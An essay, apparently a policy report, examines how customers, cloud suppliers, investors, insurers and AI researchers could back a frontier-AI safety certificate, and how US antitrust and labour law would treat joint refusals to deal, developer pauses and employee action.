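Governments are large customers, and they can also tell their contractors what to buy. US federal agencies generally use a cloud service only after it has passed FedRAMP, a security review that relies on accredited outside assessors. FedRAMP protects government data and doesn't test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it shows that an agency can make a certificate a routine condition of purchase.

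In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic's safety limits in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It ordered its offices in March to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The disputed contract was worth $200 million, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. This was less than 1% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue, though the ban on contractors made the total loss larger.

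Anthropic challenged the exclusion, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its AI model Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions didn't matter under the procurement statute. A California judge had already set aside a parallel decision under a different statute. The Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

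If a certification standard required developers to build similar limits into their models, a developer might lose defence contracts by earning the certificate. It would have to weigh that loss against the business other buyers would withdraw if it had no certificate.

The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal even after declaring an urgent security risk. That is about as long as the whole refusal in the hypothetical example, so an agency that has built a model deeply into its systems would have to threaten a much longer refusal.

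### Where the business goes instead

The Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, as it had when Google left Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI contract. Employee protests led Google to let that contract lapse in 2019, and Palantir took over the work. Lovely notes that Maven later became the way the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI in classified settings.

Despite such leakage, the developer that buyers refuse can still lose money. In the hypothetical example, it loses $1.5 billion wherever its customers go. But if they go to another uncertified developer, safety doesn't improve, and a rival that spent nothing on compliance gets the sales. Buyers should therefore promise to buy only from certified developers, instead of boycotting a particular one.

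That promise is realistic only once at least one certified developer sells a good enough model. Until then, the buyers would have to go without one, and few would agree to that. But the first developer to be certified could win a lot of business. If it captured all the spending that moved in the example and had the same 50% margin, it would gain $1.5 billion, nearly three times the cost of compliance.

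Open-weight models are harder to control by refusing to deal with their developers, because companies can run the models on their own machines and may have no purchase or subscription to cancel. Buyers can still promise not to use uncertified open models, and cloud companies can decline to host them, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

Foreign developers selling to the participating buyers would face the same condition as domestic ones. A foreign developer that sells mainly at home, to customers who never joined, would lose nothing. The blog Astral Codex Ten concedes a similar limit on a joint refusal by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, since Meta or China's DeepSeek could still build the model in question. It suggests the refusal could still give the industry a standard to rally around, or governments a place to start.

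Uncertified developers can also keep business through intermediaries. A bank that cancels its contract with one may still use the same model inside another company's accounting program. The Pentagon dealt with part of this problem by extending its ban to contractors. Private buyers could ask their software suppliers which models they use, though some suppliers will switch models from one month to the next.

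### Suppliers with shares in the developer

A developer without computing power can't train new models or run the ones it sells. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell its models through their cloud services, and these sales brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. One of these companies could therefore cut off both computing power and a route to customers, which no group of ordinary buyers could do.

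Google or Amazon would also lose a great deal by refusing to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The fees it pays to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Both suppliers also owned part of Anthropic at the time of the filing, Amazon roughly 9% and Google at least 6.6%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached in November, a 9% stake would be worth about $135 billion. If a refusal cut the share price by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $13.5 billion on paper, in addition to the lost sales.

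Ownership gives Amazon and Google a reason to care about accidents, since a disaster could destroy the value of their shares. But it also makes a public suspension expensive for them, so they are more likely to press for changes in private. Google also sells competing models, so if it cut off a rival over safety, customers would have reason to question its motives.

At least one supplier can end its contract with an AI developer early. SpaceX, which also develops AI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs to May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and Muppidi and Hirsch say the earliest possible exit is in 2027. SpaceX wouldn't need a safety clause to leave, but it could promise in advance to cancel if Anthropic lost its certificate.

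Further up the supply chain, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the advanced chips on which Anthropic depends. TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, so if it refused to supply a developer, it could probably sell that capacity to someone else. But the chips reach developers through other companies, so TSMC would have to trace them to their final users. Chip designers could hurt their own investments by refusing a developer. Nvidia, for example, was due to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when Anthropic listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

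The reported terms of these deals cover minimum spending, ownership limits and cancellation. None depends on a safety certificate.

### Investors

Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported strong demand for Anthropic's shares in November. Orders reached nearly seven times the number on offer, so an investor who refused to buy because of safety concerns would have left more shares for the others. The sale raised $81.3 billion, almost all of it for the company.

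The company did not urgently need the money either. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is well short of its long-term computing commitments, so investors could have more leverage if revenue growth slowed and it had to raise money again.

Ordinary shareholders can't use their votes to make Anthropic seek certification. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. Most of the shares held by strategic business partners carry no votes.

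Investors have more influence before they hand over the money. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if it meets performance targets, and Amazon's further commitment of up to $15 billion also has conditions. Future deals like these could require a safety certificate. Lenders could charge a higher interest rate while a borrower has no certificate.

### Insurers

Unlike a nuclear plant, a large AI developer can operate with very little insurance for its worst risks. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophe, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models, but only up to $50 million. Anthropic held more than 2,600 times that amount in cash at the end of June. It has also absorbed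 part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Executives may worry more about directors-and-officers insurance, which protects their personal wealth if someone sues them. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that this insurance could help enforce the September accord. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that if a company's internal controls found a safety problem, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny its executives cover. That would give executives a reason to keep problems out of the report. An insurer could avoid this by requiring a certificate before selling the policy, then honouring the policy when a developer reported a fault and fixed it.

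Insurers could also influence AI developers through the developers' customers. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. If a shop's policy has this exclusion and its chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the shop might have to pay any resulting claim itself.

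By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions. Most AI risks remain in policies that neither include nor exclude them.

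The standard exclusions give customers no reason to choose a safer developer. Verisk defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition applies however careful the developer is. An insurer could restore cover for harm caused by certified models, which would give each customer its own reason to prefer a certified developer without having to join a boycott.

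AIUC has come closest to this. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. The insurance covers what its voice agents do for customers. Certification puts a system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile tests, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The ElevenLabs policy shows that an insurer can tie cover to a standard, though for a product much narrower than a frontier model.

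AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification chooses the auditor who collects the rest of the evidence, according to the security specialist Zeltser. Whoever pays the claims has a reason to be strict, but AIUC can also sell more policies if more companies pass. A buyer would learn more from the certificate if the insurer published its claims data and a separate body decided who passed.

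Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liabilities. This could make insurance available for large accidents, but developers would no longer have to satisfy private insurers, unless the government itself asked for a certificate.

### Research staff

The case for researchers' bargaining power is that few people can do their work. According to Astral Codex Ten, good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and a company threatened with losing a dozen of its best would want to negotiate regardless of what labour law required. Most employers can hope to hire substitutes during a strike, but an AI developer would struggle to find enough people who knew how to train its next model.

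A refusal by researchers would take longer to hurt a developer than a refusal by customers. Models already on sale keep running when researchers stop work, so Anthropic would not immediately lose the $6.6 million in annual revenue it earns per employee. The damage would come when the next model was late, which can matter within a quarter or two because customers switch to better models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a slowdown for the company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers liking its models less than those of its rivals.

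Automation could take away specialists' power to hold up a project by refusing to work on it. If a project needs 40 specialists and ten refuse, the other 30 may be unable to finish in time. But if AI agents later allow 15 people to do the same project, the company can leave out the ten who object. Each of those 15 might have more power than before, but the company could choose people who are willing to continue.

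Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. That timing is uncertain, but developers are trying to make it happen. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, in the belief that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Researchers are therefore helping build the systems that could end their bargaining power. If they want a safety standard, they have good reason to ask for it while developers still need them.

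When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them about twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to the board and to keep DeepMind's technology away from the military. Lovely recounts that the board met only once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. Google now sells AI to the Pentagon for classified work.

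The founders had given up a fortune in exchange for a promise that no outsider could enforce. A certifier could at least have announced that the board had stopped meeting, but somebody would still have had to act on the announcement. Google's pay rises show how an employer can buy off the people most likely to act.

For most employees, the main obstacles to leaving are unvested shares and visas. Anthropic's stock market listing may help long-serving staff afford to leave by making it easier to sell the shares they own, but newer employees can now see from the share price how much they would forfeit. A worker on an H-1B visa, common among foreign researchers in the United States, usually has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor. Some non-profit research organisations could help because they are exempt from the annual limit on these visas, but they would have to offer genuine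 jobs and might suddenly need dozens.

Employers can also recruit from rivals, and a rival whose researchers don't object can continue the work. Milder protests have achieved little. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 600 Google employees later asked the company to refuse classified work, but the Pentagon deals went ahead. Google had fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

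Scarcity doesn't protect individuals very well either. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information about experiments with models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. Astral Codex Ten's author believes the accusations were false, but either way, the company judged that it could do without the three researchers. The threat to leave is much stronger when dozens of employees make it together, and a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping those who want to organise.

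The organisers' public demands so far don't include a certificate, but employees could use one to define the red line in a joint pledge. If they agreed to stop work on the next model whenever the certifier suspended the certificate, they wouldn't have to argue with the company, or with each other, about whether it had crossed the line.

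## US antitrust law on businesses that refuse to deal together

A cloud company that decides on its own to drop an uncertified AI developer will rarely break US antitrust law. If three cloud companies agree to drop the developer, the developer can sue them for three times its losses, and the court may refuse to consider their safety reasons. This is a problem for certification schemes because joint refusals hurt a developer most.

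Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring cases, but businesses and individuals bring most of them. A court first asks whether there was an agreement, and between whom. It then applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without examining its effects or the reasons for it. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, and must also decide which justifications count.

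### When separate decisions become an agreement

A business may normally choose whom it deals with, provided it decides alone. The main exception is for monopolists, which section 2 of the Sherman Act restricts. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted that a soap maker could announce its terms in advance and drop dealers who ignored them. Microsoft could therefore announce that it will rent no computers to uncertified developers, and Amazon could read the announcement and do the same, because copying a competitor isn't an agreement with it. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the point that tacit coordination among a few large companies doesn't violate section 1.

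It can be hard to tell whether a refusal is one company's decision or several companies'. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, exclusive access to its model Claude Mythos to fix security flaws in their own systems. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, warns that this arrangement, Project Glasswing, could count as a joint refusal to deal with the companies left out. Google, for example, can use the model to secure its browser before a smaller rival can. But if Anthropic alone chose the partners, the excluded companies face a refusal by a single supplier, so Singh's argument is stronger if the partners had a say in whom to exclude.

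Competitors can also form an agreement without speaking to one another. In the 1930s, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors. He asked each to require cinemas showing its films after their first run to charge at least 25 cents and keep those films out of double bills. Every letter named all eight distributors, and they largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the request. It inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and each risked losing business if it acted alone. The Court held that it was enough that they knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

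In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us asked toy makers, one at a time, not to sell warehouse clubs the same toys that it stocked. The toy makers didn't want to give up sales to the clubs while their competitors kept them, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances from one to another. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another as well as with the chain.

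A certifier could end up in the position of Toys "R" Us. Suppose it signs separate contracts with ten banks, and each bank promises to buy only from certified developers. If each bank would have signed regardless of what the others did, there are probably only ten separate contracts. But if the certifier tells each bank that its promise takes effect only when the other nine have signed, a court could easily find an agreement among all ten. Conditional promises make people willing to join a refusal to deal, but they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

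The subscribers who sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development will face the same question. The heads of three competitors praised Dario Amodei's essay, which isn't the same as promising to delay a model. But if the companies later held back models that each would otherwise have released, the subscribers could argue that the essay was an invitation and that the three executives accepted it by praising the essay.

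### Who agreed, and which test applies

Courts are more suspicious of horizontal agreements, which are between competitors, than of vertical agreements, which are between a supplier and its customer. A bank that writes a certification requirement into its contract with a developer has made a vertical agreement. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors, so courts would judge the bank's contract under the rule of reason.

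According to Felstead, courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. Between these two standards is a "quick look", which courts use for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

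The court's choice of test often decides the case. If cloud companies jointly cut off a developer and the court applied the per se rule, the judge would exclude any expert testimony that the developer's model was dangerous.

### The burner that couldn't get gas

In the 1950s the American Gas Association, a trade body, tested gas burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, twice submitted a ceramic burner for heating houses but never received the seal. According to the company, gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner, so customers had no reason to buy one. Radiant Burners sued the association and ten of its members: two utilities, two pipeline companies and six manufacturers of gas burners.

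In its amended complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that rival manufacturers and the utilities had seats on the association's committee. It also claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that the association had approved.

The lower courts dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the public, which could still buy plenty of other burners. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), holding that a conspiracy to refuse gas for unapproved burners was illegal by its nature. Radiant Burners therefore didn't have to prove harm to the public, even if the company was so small that its ruin would barely affect the economy.

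The court decided only that the complaint described a violation if its allegations were true. Nobody had yet proved that the tests were unfair or that the utilities had conspired. The court did not decide what would happen if a burner that leaked failed a fair test.

However, a fair test may not protect certifiers. The Court based its reasoning on the refusal to supply gas rather than on the quality of the tests. Radiant Burners could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if buyers could get no gas for them. An AI developer without computing power is in much the same position, no matter how good its models are.

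### From red cards to x-rays

The leading case on private enforcement involved the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose 176 member manufacturers complained that competitors were copying their dress designs and selling the copies for less. The designs had no patent or copyright protection, so the members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut them off. The guild circulated white cards listing the shops that cooperated and red cards listing those that didn't.

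The guild had most of the parts of a certification scheme. It kept a register of designs, sent inspectors into shops and audited its members' books. Its trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and it heavily fined members who sold to a red-carded shop. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court counted these arrangements against the guild and called it an "extra-governmental agency". The guild's members sold more than 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so most shops couldn't do without them.

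The FTC had declined to hear much of the guild's evidence that the boycott was reasonable and necessary, and the Court approved. The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying had been unlawful in every state. AI developers that jointly punished a careless competitor would therefore gain little by proving that the competitor was breaking a safety law.

The per se rule on boycotts narrowed in 1985. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest. In 1978 its members expelled a shop called Pacific without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost a yearly rebate, most recently worth about $10,000. An appeals court held that expelling it without a fair procedure was illegal per se.

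The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. It said that in earlier per se boycotts, the boycotters had generally cut a competitor off from something it needed, had often dominated the market, and had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. The Court gave *Radiant Burners* as an example, describing it as the denial of a "necessary certification". A purchasing cooperative normally helps small shops compete, so Pacific would have to show that this one had market power or controlled something essential.

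It is unclear how many of these features a plaintiff must show. The Court said that a boycott need not have all of them to be illegal per se. But the law firm Severson's digest of a later case, in which journalists sued a Hollywood press association, lists all of them as requirements. The journalists lost their per se argument partly because film companies, not the association, controlled access to the stars.

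The *Northwest* decision also limits how far an appeals procedure can protect a certifier. The Court held that fair procedure can't make a per se boycott lawful, and that a lack of fair procedure can't turn a lawful expulsion into a per se boycott. Procedure matters more when a statute authorises the body. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered members to disconnect their private telephone lines to an outside broker without telling him why. Securities law let the exchange discipline people in ways that would otherwise have been illegal, but only if it treated them fairly. The reported plan for the Standards Authority includes no statute giving it similar powers.

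Escaping the per se rule doesn't guarantee victory. In the 1970s a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, which wanted them for checking claims. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the group called itself a "union" in the hope that the label would keep antitrust law away. (Employees who bargain over their own work have a genuine exemption, but an agreement among independent dentists doesn't become one because of its name.)

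In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to dentists who had jointly refused to give insurers x-rays, but the dentists still lost under the rule of reason. The Court didn't require the FTC to define the market or to show that the policy had made dental care more expensive. It also rejected the argument that withholding x-rays protected the quality of care. That argument amounted to claiming that insurers would make bad decisions if they had more information, and sellers may not jointly withhold information from customers for that reason.

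The case also contains a passage useful to organisers of a buyers' pledge. According to the passage, courts have generally limited the per se rule to firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Go Syfert quotes the passage in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Indiana Fed'n of Dentists*, a page that collects later citations of the case.

### Why "competition is unsafe" failed

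The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that engineers would otherwise bid deceptively low to win work, then cut corners, and that people would get hurt. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

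The justices held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court may not ask whether competition is good or bad for a particular trade. They did not claim that cheap engineering is safe, but in their view exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe points out that the engineers' defence closely resembles the argument against an AI race, which is that competition makes developers spend too little on safety.

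But the Court accepted that some professional ethical rules can promote competition, for example by preventing deception. Building on this, O'Keefe concludes that courts might apply the rule of reason to a professional code if a professional body issues it, it doesn't directly affect prices or output, and it corrects a market failure such as customers' ignorance. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a full examination of a dental association's limits on price advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work. AI engineers likewise know far more than their clients about whether a model is safe, so a code that forbids them to build unsafe AI might qualify for the rule of reason.

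O'Keefe's closest precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). The association had told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who practised unscientific medicine, and applied this rule to chiropractors. An appeals court declined to condemn the rule per se because the doctors said they were acting out of respect for scientific method. O'Keefe claims only that AI engineers have a plausible argument for the same treatment, not that their code would then be upheld. That caution is justified, because the medical association lost under the rule of reason when *Wilk* went back to the trial court, and lost again on appeal in 1990.

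A code for AI engineers would have two further weaknesses. First, a developer could portray it as job protection, because people organising AI staff openly say that automated research threatens researchers' jobs. This would weaken O'Keefe's suggestion that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the code, which would otherwise help them in court. Second, the code's benefits must go to the customers. The engineers could argue that clients can't tell whether a model will leak their data, but the danger that the model might help someone attack strangers would not count.

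### Certificates that inform and certificates that bind

A certifier that only publishes its opinion is in a much better legal position than one that can make others follow it. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), the maker of an unusual rod for oil-well pumps sued because the institute had been slow to approve it. The appeals court ruled for the institute because oil companies were free to buy unapproved rods. It held that a body that evaluates products without making anyone follow its advice doesn't violate section 1 merely by withholding a favourable opinion.

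In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), doctors who performed an operation to correct short-sightedness sued the academy for calling it experimental, which they said had driven patients away. They lost because the academy hadn't forbidden its members to perform it or punished those who did. The court regarded arguments about which treatments work as part of competition.

These cases protect even a certificate that causes a developer to lose a lot of business, as long as each customer decides for itself how to respond. A certifier could call a model unsafe on its website and send that verdict to every bank in the country. It would take on more antitrust risk if it made the banks promise to act on it.

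A body that only gives advice can still be held liable if competitors rig that advice. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of the leading manufacturer was vice-chairman of the society's committee on boilers. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like those made by Hydrolevel, a competitor, and the committee's chairman answered it in a way that made them look unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable because it had given these volunteers the authority to speak in its name.

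In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were immune from antitrust liability because many governments turned the code into law, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

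In the passage of *Allied Tube* most relevant to certification, which O'Keefe quotes, the Court noted that any agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing them. Most lower courts have therefore applied the rule of reason to private standard-setting.

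The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take particular care in setting thresholds. If a threshold caught only the open-weight models of other companies, those companies would ask who had voted for it. The founders would be at less legal risk if independent experts set the thresholds and answered questions about them, published their reasons, and did this work without any developer's employees present.

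### Four ways to use a certificate

The safest design is for each buyer to decide on its own. A bank reads the certifier's public list and stops buying from an uncertified developer because it doesn't trust the model. If 50 other banks do the same, there is still no agreement under section 1 as long as each decided for itself. Each bank should record its own reasons, and none should ask what the others intend to do. The legal risk increases if bank executives meet at a conference and assure one another that they will all keep refusing to buy. The practical drawback is that a bank may not want to go first without knowing what the others will do.

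If the banks instead pledge jointly, they have an agreement, and it is partly horizontal because banks compete with one another. But they don't compete with the developer, and they aren't trying to stop anyone from doing business with a rival bank. The passage from the Indiana dentists' case therefore gives them a good argument for the rule of reason, though a court might not accept it. Their argument would be much weaker if Google or another company that sells its own models joined the pledge, because the group would then include a competitor of the developer. If the buyers also agreed on what they would pay for AI, they would be fixing prices.

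Under the rule of reason, the buyers would need to show that their agreement benefits competition. They could argue that a bank can't judge a frontier model on its own, and that a shared inspection costs less than 50 separate ones and makes models easier to compare. This argument works for a test of whether a model leaks customer data, but works badly for a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon, because the benefit goes mainly to people outside the sale. Buyers would therefore have the most difficulty defending the clauses that matter most to the public.

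The buyers can lower their antitrust risk by letting each participant ignore a suspension whenever it wants, but this makes the threat less believable. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer complied only if it put the chance of refusal above about 37%. If buyers are free to ignore a suspension, the developer may well put the chance below that.

Certification would have the most leverage if cloud providers jointly cut off an uncertified developer, but this design is also the closest to *Radiant Burners*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be competitors agreeing to withhold something the developer needs. Google also sells rival models, and Amazon and Google have both held shares in Anthropic. A court could find all the features that *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* described. The cloud companies might argue that the developer could rent computers elsewhere or build its own data centre,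 but the easier that is, the less their refusal would achieve. Any one of them could refuse on its own with far less legal risk.

In the fourth design, developers agree to pause when an auditor reports a failure. Felstead considers this the form of safety collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, and courts usually hold agreements to limit output illegal per se. The risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. There is little risk if each pauses by its own choice under public pressure, because they have made no agreement, but a signed contract with one another carries a considerable risk of per se treatment.

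OpenAI's charter shows how a developer can move from acting alone to agreeing with a rival. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence, it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

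Alaga and Schuett propose a mutual auditor that signs a separate contract with each developer. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct contract among developers because an independent auditor applies objective tests. But each developer promises to pause when a competitor's model fails, so one company's failure reduces another's output. A court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement, as in *Interstate Circuit*, since few developers would make that promise unless their rivals did too.

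The developers could reduce this risk by replacing the automatic pause with a duty to test by a deadline, after which each developer would pause only its own models that fail. Each would then be pausing because of evidence about its own product, which looks more like a safety standard than a cut in output. The rule would still be an agreement if the developers made it together, and a plaintiff could argue that the deadline or pass mark was stricter than necessary. But the developers would have a better case for being judged under the rule of reason.

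The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the work of standards bodies. If participants notify the authorities, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks joint test design would often qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so an agreement to pause may not. He leaves open whether a mutual auditor could qualify as a standards body.

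Other kinds of cooperation between developers carry less antitrust risk than they may fear. Felstead expects that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or release dates. An auditor that sees every developer's unreleased models would need strict rules against passing on such information, because even a hint that a rival's launch is three months late is commercially valuable.

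### Whether catastrophic risk is different

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any sale. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test.

In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court relied on customers to consider safety along with price when choosing between offers. A city buying a bridge has good reason to, because it will own the bridge and be responsible for it. But a bank buying an AI model has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so competition for its business won't do much to make models safer. Lawsuits can't make up for this, because the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any developer could pay. An agreement that paused only models that had failed a safety test, and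 only until they passed, would restrict competition where customers' choices protect the public least.

But a falling bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. In *Professional Engineers*, the society told the Court about the danger to the public, and the Court refused to weigh it. Chemical companies likewise can't justify an agreement to produce less by pointing to their factories' air pollution. The argument for treating AI differently therefore depends on how large and permanent the harm would be. A judge who accepted it would have to decide how much danger justifies an agreement, a decision that *Professional Engineers* leaves to Congress.

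The argument may work better as a reason to avoid the per se rule. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply that rule to arrangements they have little experience with, or in industries where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. For example, football teams have to agree on the size of the field. The developers could say that judges have never seen a pause like theirs. But under the rule of reason they would still have to show a benefit to customers, perhaps that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it. That may be true, but it's an odd defence because the agreement keeps a product off the market.

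A developer's lawyers also have to consider the cost of testing in court whether a pause is legal. Felstead describes years of litigation with triple damages and follow-on class actions. Favourable guidance from federal agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. So a pause that a court would eventually have upheld may never happen, because each company's lawyers advise against being the test case.

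## US labour law on pressure by AI employees and unions

Antitrust law gives employees more freedom to act together than it gives their employers. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves on a pause. If their researchers went on strike for the same pause, the companies' competitors and customers would have much less to sue over. But labour law largely rules out the tactic that worked for Florida's tomato pickers, pressuring their employers' customers.

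The main statute is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Congress added restrictions on unions in 1947 and 1959. The National Labor Relations Board hears complaints under the Act, and federal courts review its decisions.

### Who the Act covers

The Act covers most private-sector employees, however well paid, but excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, firing, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. A researcher who assigns work to three colleagues and answers for their results may well be one. Supervisors can join a union, but the Act doesn't stop the company from firing them for it.

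Courts also exclude managers from the law's protection, meaning employees who help set company policy, even if nobody reports to them. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors at a private university were managers because they effectively decided what to teach, whom to admit and how to grade. An AI developer could argue that senior researchers who choose which models to train are managers too. The law may therefore give the least protection to the people whose departure would hurt the company most. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is excluded. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiles a product manager at Google who organises other tech workers, and a product manager may manage a product without supervising anyone or setting policy.

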